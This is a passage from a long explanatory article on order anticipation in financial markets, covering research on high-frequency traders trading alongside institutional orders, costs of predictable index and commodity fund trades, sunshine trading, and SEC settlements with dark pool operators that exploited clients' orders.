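| Swedish data | Sell | Buy | Mostly stays up |

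During the early hours of the average buy order, the HFTs sold about $20,000 of shares on balance. They had bought these back after about seven hours and continued buying. In orders still running after 20 hours of trading, they had bought about $300,000 on balance. They joined sell orders sooner, after about two hours.

Only about a sixth of the buy orders and a tenth of the sell orders lasted long enough for HFTs to join them to a statistically significant extent. Even these fractions may be too high. In the paper's table of averages for every second hour, the HFTs' position in the fund's direction is significant at the usual 5 percent level only at hour 15, when 206 buy orders and 77 sell orders were still running.

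HFTs and institutions might have been responding to the same market conditions. To check this, van Kervel and Menkveld matched each order with a period when none of the four institutions was trading the stock but volume, volatility, returns and the balance of buying and selling were similar. HFTs traded against price moves in these periods too, but mostly did not switch sides. Ordinary inventory management doesn't explain the switch either, since the HFTs bought far more than they had sold.

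The HFTs also seemed to choose which orders to join. Van Kervel and Menkveld judged how informed an order was by the price change that remained 24 hours after it ended, net of general market moves. On average, 5.7 of the original 8.5 basis points remained. HFTs joined to a significant extent only in the third of orders with the largest lasting price changes. This fits back-running, since a copier profits only if the fund is right. But good news that came out late in the order, or soon after it, could also have led HFTs to buy and kept the price up.

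An order cost the fund $4,480 more when HFTs' trading alongside it was one standard deviation stronger, which roughly doubles the average cost of $4,294. The HFTs' gross revenue rose by only $850, so most of the fund's extra cost must have gone to others who sold to it at the higher prices. The $4,480 probably overstates the harm, as van Kervel and Menkveld warn, because an order that moves the price a lot is easier to detect.

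Funds seemed to notice when HFTs joined their orders. In the orders that HFTs joined most strongly, the funds traded an average of 6,530 shares every five minutes before the HFTs' position turned in their favor, and 3,020 afterward. Van Kervel and Menkveld interpret the slowdown as a response to detection, though a fund that had nearly finished its order might have slowed down anyway.

### Canada's fee on messages

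A rule change allows a cleaner test because it alters what HFTs do while the funds change nothing. On April 1, 2012, Canada's market regulator began charging traders in proportion to the messages they sent to exchanges. HFTs, which constantly revise their quotes, cut their daily messages by about 20 percent. In *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, Korajczyk and Murphy (2018) examined how costs changed across about 1.2 million institutional orders between January 2012 and June 2013.

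They split the cost into a fixed part, which reflects the spread, and a part that grows with order size. After the fee took effect, the fixed part rose by about three basis points and the part that grows with size fell by about 15 percent. Orders under about $2 million became more expensive, and larger ones became cheaper.

The study also sorted institutions by how profitable their past trades had been. For the most successful group, the part of trading costs that grows with order size fell by 28 percent. The fall for the others was small and statistically weaker. If past profits are a sign of good research, cheap messages had raised trading costs most for the institutions with the best research.

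HFTs can raise a fund's costs without trying to anticipate its orders. A market maker who has sold shares to a fund will want to buy them back, and if the fund is still buying, the two compete for the same shares. Korajczyk and Murphy found that HFTs with moderate positions normally reversed 21.6 percent of them over the next 15 minutes, but 32.4 percent while an institutional order was running. They attribute the difference to what HFTs had inferred from the order. But a market maker who keeps selling to the same buyer also takes on more risk, and might reverse the position faster for that reason alone.

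Korajczyk and Murphy's further evidence is that HFTs traded in the same direction as the institutional orders that an observer could have predicted from public data, such as past returns and the imbalance between buy and sell orders. But the same data can help predict prices, so a program that forecast only prices and had no model of institutions might have made many of the same trades.

The fee is more persuasive evidence because large orders became cheaper once HFTs had to pay for messages. Expensive orders may attract HFTs, but that can't explain the drop. The data include only three months before the fee, though, and the fee made every quote revision more expensive, including those that market makers use to protect themselves after an ordinary trade. So the Canadian results support the claim that cheap, rapid quoting raises the cost of large, informed orders, but they don't establish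 how much of that cost comes from anticipation.

### Harmful and helpful accounts in Australia

Studies that treat HFTs as a single group may average out traders who do opposite things. Putniņš and Barbara (2020), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, used Australian regulatory data that identify every trader. They picked out 187 very active accounts, some fast and some slow, that bought and sold without building up lasting positions. Together, these accounts made up about half of all trading.

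Putniņš and Barbara estimated whether large institutional orders cost more or less when each of 187 accounts was active. About nine accounts would pass a 5 percent test by luck even if none had any effect. They therefore simulated the range of results that chance alone would produce, and the actual range was wider. To check that high trading costs had not attracted certain traders, they used instrumental variables, a method that relies only on changes in trading with an outside cause.

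The accounts fell into two groups with little in between. The harmful ones added more than ten basis points to the cost of a large order, roughly doubling it. This added up to around 437 million dollars a year in the top 200 stocks. The helpful ones reduced costs by a similar amount, leaving little or no net effect. This may be why earlier research disagreed. Brogaard, Hendershott and colleagues found that high-frequency traders had a negligible effect on institutions' costs, while Tong found that US institutions paid more on days with heavy high-frequency trading.

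Fast accounts were no more likely to be harmful than slow ones, nor were the accounts that canceled or changed their orders most often. Putniņš and Barbara point out that a large order can take hours or days to fill, so a trader who wants to exploit it doesn't need to react in milliseconds. Harmful accounts tended to concentrate on a limited set of mostly smaller stocks. Helpful accounts were more likely to hold shares overnight, which lets them keep supplying a fund whose order continues the next day.

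The traders behind harmful accounts aren't necessarily looking for institutional orders. According to the study, some may be acting on the same signals as the fund or helping to correct the price. The fund pays more either way. But defenders of anticipation would object only to penalizing traders like these, who may be making prices more accurate, and the cost figures can't be used to tell them apart from predators.

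The practical advice for a fund is the same whatever the motive. Putniņš and Barbara suggest pausing an order, or looking for one large counterparty, when harmful accounts are active. The Australian regulator, where Barbara worked, was already using a similar method to look for manipulation.

### Whether prices contain less information

None of these five trade-record studies tests the last step in the critics' argument, that funds do less research as a result. Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, examined that step using share prices. The more investors have worked out about a company's announcement in advance, the more of the resulting price change should happen before the announcement rather than after it.

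Using SEC data on 54,879 stock-quarters (one stock over one quarter counts as one), Weller found that prices contained 9 to 13 percent less information for each standard deviation of additional algorithmic trading. The shortfall appeared up to a month before scheduled announcements. He sees a conflict between getting information into prices quickly and giving people a reason to gather it. Algorithms may be good at spreading existing information while discouraging people from finding more.

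His result supports the critics, but less strongly than it may seem. It covers all algorithmic trading, including by market makers that help funds, so it doesn't isolate order anticipation. The information missing from prices was also about to become public, which is close to the case that Aquilina and Ysusi consider harmless. Investors who traded during that month got less accurate prices, until the company's announcement corrected the prices.

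A delay could still do damage if people made decisions in the meantime. Yan (2019), a dissertation at Duke University, found that companies' investment responded less to their share prices when there was more algorithmic trading, and that their operating performance later got worse. Managers sometimes learn from their own share price because it reflects many outside investors' views of the company's prospects. If those investors do less research, managers can learn less from the price. The link to performance is only suggestive, since heavy algorithmic trading and weaker performance later could share a cause.

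The evidence that anticipating large orders shifts money away from informed funds is stronger than the evidence that it reduces research. The transfer can be seen in individual orders, but the effect on research has to be inferred from algorithmic trading as a whole.

### Who gains and who loses, from seconds to weeks

Small investors gain immediately because their orders usually trade in full at the quoted price, so their costs depend on the spread rather than on how the market responds to a long series of trades. Korajczyk and Murphy quote Warren Buffett's remark that small investors have "never had it so good", although he thought speed had made big orders more expensive. They also cite a study by Malinova, Park and Riordan, which found that the effective spread retail traders paid widened by 0.9 basis points when Canada's message fee discouraged HFTs.

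Many institutional orders are also small enough to benefit from cheap messages. If the saving from the Canadian fee grew in proportion to order size, the fee made a $4 million order about three basis points ($1,200) cheaper and a $500,000 order 2.25 basis points (about $113) more expensive. Cheap messages reverse these gains and losses. The average parent order in Beason and Wahal's US data was for $287,000, well below the size at which the fee would make no difference to cost.

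Over hours or days, the clearest losers are funds with good information that need a long time to trade on it. Much of what they lose goes to whoever sells to them, which may be another pension fund. Van Kervel and Menkveld suggest that some of it may also reach small investors. Competing HFTs might accept losses when they first take the other side of an order because this helps them find the few large orders worth joining. Small orders would then get better prices at the expense of large ones.

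Large funds that trade without special information are harmed less than their size would suggest. In Sweden, HFTs sold to buyers in the early hours of an order and did not trade in the same direction as the less informed orders to any significant extent. These results don't extend to funds whose lenders force them to sell, because none of the four institutions studied was a heavily indebted hedge fund, the kind of seller that Brunnermeier and Pedersen's predators wait for.

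Over weeks, people who never trade near a large order may also be worse off. An investor who buys shares three weeks before an earnings announcement may get a narrow spread but a less accurate price. On a $10,000 purchase, a spread that is one basis point narrower saves at most a dollar, while a price that is 1 percent too high costs $100. The price could equally be too low, so inaccurate prices don't make such investors poorer on average, but they do make each purchase riskier.

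## Index funds and commodity funds that announce their trades

An index fund holds the shares on a published list, such as the roughly 500 large US companies in the S&P 500. When the company that runs the index replaces one share with another, every fund that follows the list has to sell the old share and buy the new one. The index company announces the change in advance, so anyone can work out what the funds will trade, on which day and roughly how much, without looking for patterns in market data. The funds' purchases don't reflect any special knowledge of the new company, so a trader who buys ahead of them isn't copying anyone's research.

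### Why index funds buy at the close

Index companies calculate their indexes from closing prices and add a new share at the closing price on the last day before the change. A fund that buys at that price matches the index, however high the price is. A fund that buys two days earlier may end up ahead of the index or behind it, and investors tend to treat either result as a flaw. Fund managers call the typical size of these gaps tracking error.

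Index funds usually trade in the closing auction, where the exchange fills all matching orders at one price at the end of the day. According to *Strategic Index Reconstitution* (2026), traders who hope to profit from these trades may buy before index changes are announced, adjust their positions afterward, and sell as the index funds buy.

ETF Stream's *The hidden costs of indexing* gives an example of a share that costs $10.00 before the announcement and $10.15 when it joins the index. A fund that buys 100,000 shares at the close pays $15,000 more than it would have paid before the news. But the index also adds the share at $10.15, so the fund reports no loss. If the share had joined the index at $10.00, the same purchases would have left the fund visibly behind the index.

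Tesla, which joined the S&P 500 in 2020, was the largest addition ever relative to the size of the index. Greenwood and Sammon (2024), in *The Disappearing Index Effect*, found that Tesla's return exceeded the index's by about 53 percentage points between just before the announcement and the day after it joined.

Most of this gain in Tesla's share price came between the announcement and the change to the index, with only 5.2 percentage points in the days around the announcement and 4.5 in the days around the change. The gap between the two is usually under ten days, but Tesla's lasted 32, and Greenwood and Sammon point out that other good news about the company may have come out in that time. The funds paid about 50% more than they would have before the announcement, but nobody can say how much of the increase was due to their trades being predictable.

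### What holders pay

In *The index premium and its hidden cost for index funds*, Petajisto (2011) estimated this cost for 1990 to 2005. Between the announcement of an index change and the date it took effect, shares joining the S&P 500 rose by an average of 8.8 percent and shares leaving it fell by 15.1 percent. For the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, the average rise was 4.7 percent and the average fall 4.6 percent. Index funds buy after the rise and sell after the fall, which Petajisto estimated cost them at least 0.21 to 0.28 percent a year for the S&P 500 and 0.38 to 0.77 percent for the Russell 2000.

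The S&P figure is easy to check roughly. Greenwood and Sammon's data show about 24 changes a year. The average addition makes up 0.09 percent of the index's value and the average deletion 0.03 percent. With Petajisto's price moves, the yearly cost is

24 × (0.09% × 8.8% + 0.03% × 15.1%) ≈ 0.30%

This counts the whole price move as a cost, which overstates the cost if some of the move reflected news about the companies and understates it if early buyers had raised the price before the announcement.

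### Why the price jump shrank

By the 2010s most of the price jump had disappeared. Greenwood and Sammon report these average abnormal returns, measured from just before the announcement to just after the change:

| | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010–2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares joining the S&P 500 | +3.4% | +7.4% | +5.2% | +1.0% |
| Shares leaving it | −4.6% | −16.1% | −12.4% | −0.6% |

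Neither figure in the last column is statistically different from zero. If these figures replace Petajisto's price moves in the calculation above, the yearly cost falls below 0.03 percent, or $3 on $10,000.

The decline is puzzling because index funds had grown much larger. Funds that tracked the S&P 500 bought almost none of a new member's shares in the early 1990s but more than 6 percent by 2020, which should have moved prices more.

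One reason it didn't is that many new members now move up from the S&P MidCap 400, an index of medium-sized companies. Funds that track the MidCap have to sell these shares just as S&P 500 funds have to buy them. Between 2010 and 2020, 63 percent of additions came from the MidCap. Together, the funds bought a net total of only 0.3 percent of each of these companies, compared with 5.6 percent of each company that joined directly. The shares that moved up lost an average of 1.8 percent relative to the index, while the direct additions gained 5.4 percent.

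Tesla explains only a small part of that 5.4 percent gain, although Greenwood and Sammon attribute the gain to it. Their data include about 57 direct additions, so Tesla's 53 percent gain adds only about one percentage point to the average. The other direct additions still gained about 4.5 percent on average, so the index effect has shrunk much less for companies that come from outside the S&P indexes.

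Early buying might also have moved the price rise to before the announcement, in which case index funds would still be paying for it. From 100 trading days before the announcement to ten days after it, new members gained 17.2 percent in the 1990s and 19.8 percent in the 2010s. The total barely changed, but the gain before the announcement rose from 9.6 to 18.7 percent.

Greenwood and Sammon doubt that early buying explains much of the decline. S&P may have become more likely to pick companies whose shares had already risen. In the 20 days before the announcement, when they would expect early buyers to be most active, the average gain rose only from 1.5 to 2.4 percent. The additions are also hard to guess, because a committee chooses among eligible companies, and the average company it picked in the last decade of the data ranked about 50th by size among those outside the index.

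The Russell indexes are a useful comparison because their mechanical rules have always made changes fairly predictable. Even so, the average gain for companies joining the Russell 2000 from outside the Russell indexes fell from 8.3 percent in the 2000s to 3.1 percent in the 2010s. Growing predictability is unlikely to explain that drop, though the drop is small enough to be due to chance.

Greenwood and Sammon favor the explanation that more investors now stand ready to sell to the funds. In the late 1990s, net purchases of 1 percent of a company's shares raised the price by 6.75 percent. In the 2010s they raised it by 0.37 percent, or by nearly 1 percent counting only direct additions. General trading costs fell too, but mostly before the index effect disappeared. Banks have set up specialized desks for index changes, and BlackRock has more than 60 people in index research. In 2020, funds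 tracking the S&P 500 bought an average of 7.5 percent of a new member's shares, while the stake held by all institutions rose by only 0.65 percent, so other institutions must have sold most of what the funds bought.

### Funds that trade on other days

Waiting until the close to trade can still be costly. Li's *Should Passive Investors Actively Manage Their Trades?* uses ETFs' daily holdings to compare three ways of handling index changes.

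| How the ETF trades | Share of ETFs | Cost per trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows a public index and trades everything at the close on the day of the change | 56% | 0.67% |
| Spreads its trades over ten days | 7% | 0.34 points less |
| Follows an index of its own design, without announcing changes | 37% | 0.30 points less |

The first group paid three times what institutions usually pay for trades of similar size. The funds Li studied follow many different indexes, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the S&P 500 averages above.

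Spreading trades over ten days saved 0.073 percent a year, according to Li's abstract, reprinted by The Evidence-Based Investor. It also produced a tracking error of 0.106 percent. For a $1 billion fund, that means an expected saving of $730,000 a year, with results that typically differ from the index by about $1.1 million in either direction. An investor who holds the fund for decades should welcome this tradeoff, though a manager who has to explain every gap to clients might not.

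Financial Advisor's *Brace for the most expensive manic minutes of the trading year* reports that Vanguard, one of the largest managers of index funds, publishes its ETFs' holdings only at month-end, which gives it the flexibility to spread out its trades. When one of its funds switched to a different emerging-markets index, other traders knew what the fund would have to buy, so Vanguard told investors that it would keep the exact timing secret to protect the fund from front-running.

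BlackRock's Samantha Merwin defended transparency in the same article, saying it helps market makers supply what the funds need. Others in the industry objected to Li's estimate that index changes cost passive US equity ETFs an average of 0.146 percent a year. They told Gordon, in *ETF industry hits back at claim index rebalances kill returns*, that Li had not considered ways managers can keep trading costs down. Li's comparison has another weakness because managers chose how to trade, and those who spread their trades may be more skillful or may hold shares that are easier to buy.

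There is still direct evidence that the closing price on the day of the change is temporarily wrong. Swedroe's *The Hidden Costs of Index Replication* cites research on 2019 to 2023 in which additions rose 0.09 percent relative to other shares in roughly the last ten seconds before the close, then fell 0.13 percent by the next morning. A fund that bought $10 million of these shares at the close paid, on average, about $13,000 more than it would have paid at the next day's opening.

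Index providers can also reduce forced trading. Each May, Russell ranks companies by market value, and until 2007 a company that slipped from 1,000th to 1,001st place moved from the Russell 1000 to the Russell 2000. Since then, a company has moved only if it is clearly past the boundary. In the 2022 version of their study, Greenwood and Sammon suggested that the S&P committee might be promoting more companies from the MidCap partly to limit the effect on prices, though they called this speculative.

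### Rebalancing between shares and bonds

Pension funds that hold both shares and bonds can be predictable even when they don't announce their trades. Suppose a fund aims to keep 60 percent of its money in shares and 40 percent in bonds, and starts with $60 million and $40 million. If shares rise by 10 percent and bonds don't change, it has $66 million in shares out of $106 million. To get back to 60 percent, it has to sell $2.4 million of shares and buy bonds. Some funds do this on fixed dates, others when the mix has drifted too far from the target. Anyone who knows the usual targets can estimate these trades from market prices.

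Harvey, Mazzoleni and Melone (2025), in *The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing*, found that when funds hold too much in stocks, their selling lowers stock returns by 0.17 percentage points over the next day. The result held when they controlled for earlier price trends, reversals and economic news. They estimate that current rebalancing practices cost investors about $16 billion a year, or $200 per US household.

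A trader can try to profit by selling stock futures and buying bond futures before the funds trade. LeCompte's summary, *Exploiting Predictable Institutional Portfolio Rebalancing*, reports that such a strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.08 between 1997 and 2023, against 0.38 for shares alone and 0.50 for bonds. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies. These figures ignore trading costs, and the researchers tuned the strategy on the same data they tested it on, so a real trader would probably have done worse.

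Pension managers told Harvey and colleagues that they knew about the front-running but had done little about it. According to InvestmentNews' *Duke's Cam Harvey pegs cost of portfolio rebalancing at $16B*, they said it was hard to get investment committees to change their policies. The asset manager L&G (2025) argued that funds can keep their scheduled dates and still cut costs, for example by putting new contributions into whichever asset has fallen below its target share. L&G manages this kind of rebalancing for clients, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the method does reduce the amount a fund has to trade at the end of a busy month.

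### Why commodity funds have to roll

A fund that tracks the price of oil usually buys futures, because storing oil is expensive. On the New York Mercantile Exchange, one crude oil contract is for 1,000 barrels, delivered in Cushing, Oklahoma, in a particular month. To avoid taking delivery, the fund sells the contract before it expires and buys one for a later month. Traders call this a roll, and the fund has to repeat it for as long as it exists.

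Many commodity funds follow the S&P Goldman Sachs Commodity Index. Frenk and Turbeville, of the advocacy group Better Markets, explain that these funds have to roll, selling their expiring contracts and buying the next ones, between the fifth and ninth business day of each month. A trader can make the same trades a few days earlier, then reverse them while the funds roll. If the funds' trades push the expiring oil contract down by ten cents and the next one up by ten cents, the trader gains 20 cents a barrel, or $200 on each pair of contracts. A general rise or fall in the oil price has little effect on this gain, because the trader has sold one contract and bought the other.

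In *Limits to Arbitrage and Commodity Index Investment* (2010), Mou tested two strategies of this kind and found Sharpe ratios of up to 4.39 between January 2000 and March 2010. The price impact of the rolls cost index investors 3.6 percent a year. The strategies earned more when investors had more money in funds tracking the index, since the funds then had more contracts to roll.

Mou found that traders who front-ran the funds' rolls earned less when more arbitrage capital competed for the profit. Traders who enter early move prices against later entrants, and when they all close their positions during the roll, they take the other side of the funds' trades. A newcomer's profit therefore depends on how many others are making the same trade, as well as how much the funds will roll.

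Stoll and Whaley studied a broad range of commodity futures at about the same time and found little or no price effect around the roll dates, so researchers disagreed about how much the rolls cost.

### Sunshine trading

Announcing an order can also make it cheaper to execute. Admati and Pfleiderer set out the theory in 1991 in *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium*. An announcement can show that the trader has no private information, so others needn't fear that the price will move against them after they trade. It also gives them time to raise money and enter the market. In their model, traders who announce usually pay less, but everyone else may end up better or worse off.

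Other traders may lose because the remaining anonymous orders are more likely to come from somebody with private information. Suppose ten traders each place an order, and one of them has private information. If four of the other nine announce their orders, one in six of the remaining orders is informed. Market makers then have reason to charge the five uninformed traders who stayed silent a wider spread.

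*Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades* (Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues, 2015) tested the theory on the United States Oil Fund (USO), which published its roll dates on its website. A trader told the *Wall Street Journal* that profiting from the fund was "like taking candy from a baby". By February 2009 the fund held $3.9 billion, and in that month's roll it had to sell 85,055 expiring contracts, 16 percent of the day's volume.

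Their model adds a fading price impact to Brunnermeier and Pedersen's account of predatory trading, in which impact is permanent. A fund has to sell 20 units in the middle one of three periods, and everyone knows that the sale carries no information. The price in each period is

100 + 0.05 × (q + θq₁ + θ²q₂)

where q is net buying in the current period (negative when there is net selling), and q₁ and q₂ are net buying one and two periods earlier. The fraction of price impact that survives from one period to the next is θ. By these formulas, the fund gets the following price:

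| Impact that survives to the next period | Nobody anticipates the sale | One trader anticipates it | Many compete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $99.00 | $99.33 | $99.67 |
| 50% | $99.00 | $99.19 | $99.50 |
| 90% | $99.00 | $98.85 | $99.17 |

When the price impact of a trade fades immediately, a single trader sells about three units before the fund, buys nearly seven while the fund is selling, and sells the rest afterward. The price has recovered from the trader's early sales by the time the fund trades, so the fund gains a buyer at no loss. When most of the impact survives, those early sales are still holding down the price, and the fund does worse than if nobody had known about its sale in advance. The fund breaks even when about 76 percent of the impact survives. If many traders compete, the fund gains unless none of the impact fades.

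### What happened when the oil fund rolled

The study covers 12 monthly rolls between March 2008 and February 2009. Bessembinder and colleagues had regulatory data that identified the account behind every trade. They compared roll days with ordinary days shortly before them:

| | Expiring contract, ordinary days | Expiring contract, roll days | Next contract, ordinary days | Next contract, roll days |
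| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quoted spread, in basis points | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.51 | 1.40 |
| Contracts waiting near the best price on the side the fund needed | 48 | 53 | 19 | 21 |
| Accounts supplying liquidity | 9,698 | 10,470 | 860 | 1,416 |

Spreads narrowed and more accounts supplied liquidity, even though the fund demanded far more than usual. The extra five contracts at the bid were trivial compared with an order for 85,055, so the speed at which new orders replaced the ones that traded was what mattered. On roll days, only about 1 percent of a trade's temporary price impact remained after a minute in the expiring contract, compared with 69 percent in the next contract, where 33 percent still remained after three minutes.

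Although Bessembinder and colleagues call both markets resilient, a trader who bought the next contract in the last minute before the fund did could still have made it more expensive. The fund had some protection because it often used contracts that trade at the day's official settlement price, an average of prices between 2:28 and 2:30 p.m. The firms on the other side then made their own offsetting trades at times they chose, so everyone knew the day of the roll but generally not the minute.

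The account data showed little or no sign of predatory trading. Traders relied more than usual on selling the expiring contract before the roll and buying it back on the roll day and afterward. Their purchases absorbed part of the fund's selling, and their earlier sales shifted some of the selling pressure to the day before the roll.

The fund still paid about 0.25 percent per roll, or nearly $10 million on $3.9 billion, because prices moved against it before it traded. That was a small cost for a trade of that size, but the fund replaced its whole portfolio 12 times a year, so holders lost about 3 percent a year. Much of the fund's lag behind the oil price came instead from the cost of storing oil, which rose after the financial crisis and made later contracts cost more than expiring ones.

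These results are good evidence against the claim that predatory traders were profiting at the fund's expense. They are weaker evidence that announcing its trades saved the fund money, because the fund never rolled its futures in secret and nobody knows what that would have cost. The closest comparison is a study by Henderson, Pearson and Wang, which found that unannounced hedging trades in commodity futures moved prices substantially.

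### When an announcement attracts competition

Announcing a trade works best when other traders believe the order carries no information, many of them have the money to take the other side, and the price recovers quickly from early trades. It also helps if they know the day of the trade but not the minute. An oil fund's roll comes close to meeting these conditions. A hedge fund forced to sell by its lenders does not meet them if only a few rivals have the money to buy and those rivals would gain more by waiting.

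Index additions fall in between. Everyone knows that the funds have no private information, and many traders compete to sell to them. But an oil fund's roll leaves its total holding of oil futures about the same, while index funds buy more than 6 percent of a company and keep the shares. Other owners have to give up those shares for good, and may want a lasting price increase in return. That could be why direct additions to the S&P 500 still rose 4 or 5 percent in the 2010s, despite the competition among traders.

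### Larger bets and a Korean proposal, 2025 and 2026

Trading ahead of index changes has become a large business. *Strategic Index Reconstitution* cites a Bloomberg report that two teams at the hedge fund Millennium made about $3.7 billion in June 2026, after losing about $900 million in early 2025. The June gains came from several events, including the quarter-end rebalancing between shares and bonds, so they don't measure what index funds alone lost. The earlier loss shows that traders can lose money even when they know which way the funds will trade. If early buyers hold more shares than the funds need, the price can fall as they all try to sell.

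In South Korea, the concern in 2026 was leveraged ETFs, which multiply the daily return of a share or an index. A fund that doubles the return has to trade in the direction of the day's price move. With $100 million of its investors' money, it holds $200 million of exposure. If the price rises 10 percent, the investors' money grows to $120 million and the exposure to $220 million, so the fund has to buy $20 million more to bring its exposure back to twice the investors' money. After a 10 percent fall, it has to sell $20 million. Traders can estimate the size of these orders hours before the close.

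On July 28, 2026, the chairman of South Korea's Financial Services Commission asked fund managers to do some of this trading earlier in the day. The commission argued that concentrating it just before the close made prices more volatile. It also wanted to reduce trading by people who anticipated the funds' orders.

*Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (2026) found that spreading the trades over the day would be counterproductive. Speculators began taking positions when the market opened, so much of the price impact came long before the funds traded. The estimate depends on the study's model of how prices respond, and the data after the funds' launch cover only May 27 to July 31. But the finding matches the hypothetical example of a fund buying in ten slices, where smaller slices gave no protection against an early buyer.

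## Dark pools and the operators that exposed their clients

An oil fund may gain by announcing its trades, but a fund acting on its own research usually wants to keep its trades secret. It can send an order to a dark pool, which hides the order from other traders but not from the pool's operator, usually a broker. Between 2011 and 2016, four US operators paid a total of about $176 million to settle charges that they had misled clients about how they protected such orders.

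### Matching at the midpoint

In the simplest match, a buyer and a seller trade halfway between the best public bid and the best public ask. If those are $20.00 and $20.02, they trade at $20.01, and each saves a cent a share compared with trading immediately on an exchange. Pools also match orders at other prices. Barclays (2026) reported that 50.1 percent of July's trading in its LX pool took place at the midpoint. Another 33.6 percent took place either at the best public bid or ask, where one side usually pays the whole spread, or when the bid and ask were equal.

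Until an order trades, a dark pool hides who sent it, how large it is and whether it is to buy or sell. But a trader who sells 100 shares there learns that somebody was buying, and may suspect that the buyer wants more.

### An invented example of probing

Suppose a fund is waiting in a dark pool to buy 100,000 shares at the midpoint, now $20.01. Each 1,000 shares bought on the exchanges raises the public quotes by one cent, and each 1,000 sold lowers them by one cent.

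A trader probing a dark pool for large orders offers 100 shares at the midpoint. If no buyer were there, the offer would go unfilled and cost him nothing. It trades at once, and so do four more like it. A small order would probably have run out by now, so he concludes that a large buyer is waiting. He loses only a few dollars buying back the 500 shares he sold.

He then buys 10,000 shares on the exchanges at an average of $20.07, which raises the public quotes to $20.10 and $20.12. The midpoint is now $20.11, and he sells the 10,000 shares to the fund at that price. He gains $400 before the cost of the probes, and the fund pays $1,000 more than it would have at $20.01.

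If the fund has canceled its order, or has capped its price at $20.05, he has to sell the shares back on the exchanges at an average of $20.05 and loses $200. A minimum fill size also makes probing riskier. If the fund refuses to trade fewer than 5,000 shares at a time, a probe that finds the order leaves the prober short 5,000 shares. He loses $175 buying them back, compared with about $1 for a probe of 100 shares.

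### Four settlements

The payments below come from the orders against Pipeline and ITG and from the SEC's *Barclays, Credit Suisse Charged With Dark Pool Violations* (2016).

| Operator | What it told clients | Total paid | Response to the SEC's findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipeline (2011) | It had no trading desk trying to exploit their orders | $1.2 million | Neither admitted nor denied |
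| ITG (2015) | It traded only on clients' behalf | $20.3 million | Admitted |
| Barclays (2016) | It continuously policed its pool for predatory trading | $70 million | Admitted |
| Credit Suisse (2016) | It classified traders every month by an objective, transparent method | $84.3 million | Neither admitted nor denied |

Pipeline's total includes $100,000 each from its founder, Fred Federspiel, and its chairman, Alfred Berkeley. Half of the Barclays total and $30 million of Credit Suisse's went to New York State. Credit Suisse's payment also covered Light Pool, a second trading venue.

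### Operators that traded with their own clients

Pipeline designed its pool to deter probing. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Pipeline Trading Systems LLC* (2011), each order had to be for at least 10,000, 25,000 or 100,000 shares, depending on the stock. A reasonably priced order turned the stock's symbol orange on other clients' screens, without showing its size, its price or whether it was to buy or sell. Pipeline called the system "leak-proof" and "predator-proof".

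But Pipeline also owned a trading firm that took part in about 80 percent of the pool's volume between 2004 and 2009. To obscure the connection, Pipeline renamed the firm after its research director advised that the new name "should sound like a technology firm". The firm used market conditions, recent trades in the pool and its own test orders to try to work out whether clients were buying or selling. If it thought a client was buying, it bought the stock elsewhere and then tried to sell it to the client in the pool.

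The affiliate usually had to guess, but it had better information than other traders. Most of them had to watch a screen for orange symbols, while the affiliate received a data feed and built a database of when each symbol had been lit. Pipeline refused to give this feed to at least one market maker because it feared the firm would use it to exploit clients.

Pipeline also gave the affiliate the details of a randomized defense. After an order ended, the symbol stayed orange for a random time so that observers couldn't tell exactly when the order had gone. Clients knew about the delay but not its range, roughly one to two minutes. The affiliate knew the range and had helped choose it. Anyone who knew the upper limit could infer that an order was waiting if the symbol was still orange three minutes after a trade.

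The affiliate also influenced the minimum order sizes. For a $20 stock, a minimum of 25,000 shares instead of 100,000 meant the affiliate risked $500,000 on a guess instead of $2 million. The SEC found that Pipeline often kept minimums lower than its published criteria required, partly to reduce the affiliate's risk and partly to increase trading and commissions.

Clients could not easily see the cost in Pipeline's figures. Its main test compared a client's price with the market's volume-weighted average from ten minutes before the trade to ten minutes after. Suppose a stock trades at $20.00 when a client places a buy order. The affiliate's purchases then lift the price to $20.10, and it stays there for the ten minutes before and after the client buys. The client has paid exactly the average, but 50 basis points more than the price when it placed the order. The affiliate's traders knew which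 test Pipeline used, and their bonuses depended partly on it.

Clients' shortfalls were larger when they traded with the affiliate than when they traded with each other, though the SEC conceded that other factors may have caused much of the shortfall. For example, the affiliate may have traded mainly when no other client was available. It lost about $19.7 million on its trades between 2004 and 2006 while giving early clients someone to trade with. Some of those clients may have done better with the affiliate than in an almost empty pool. They couldn't judge that, because Pipeline hid what the affiliate was doing.

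ITG's traders could see some clients' orders directly instead of having to guess at them. ITG, the broker whose researchers recommended randomized trials of dark pools, ran a pool called POSIT and advertised itself as "agency-only", meaning it did not trade for its own account. In April 2010 it secretly opened a trading desk called Project Omega. The SEC (2015) found that for about eight months the desk received a live feed of the parent orders that other brokers had sent to ITG's execution algorithms. The feed showed each client's identity, the stock, whether the client was buying or selling, the full quantity, how much had traded and the target price.

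The SEC's order gives an example with a stock quoted at $10.00 and $10.02. Omega saw that a client was buying and bought the stock at $10.00 on a public market. When ITG's algorithm sent the client's order to POSIT, Omega sold the client the shares at $10.02.

A midpoint match would have cost the client $10.01, so Omega asked colleagues to confirm that the chosen clients' orders were set to accept the far side of the spread. When some trades happened at the midpoint anyway, the executive in charge had his staff investigate why.

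A second strategy used clients' completed trades in other firms' dark pools. If a client had just sold at the midpoint in one pool, Omega inferred that more buyers might be waiting there, without having to risk any shares by probing the pool. It bought at $10.00 on a public market and sold in that pool at $10.01.

ITG's compliance department had forbidden Omega to use client orders. But the executive who ran Omega also managed POSIT, the algorithms and the routers that sent orders between venues. In December 2010 he admitted what the desk was doing. ITG stopped the desk's trading for less than two weeks, removed the feed and let him restart. ITG closed the desk in July 2011 without having told clients about it.

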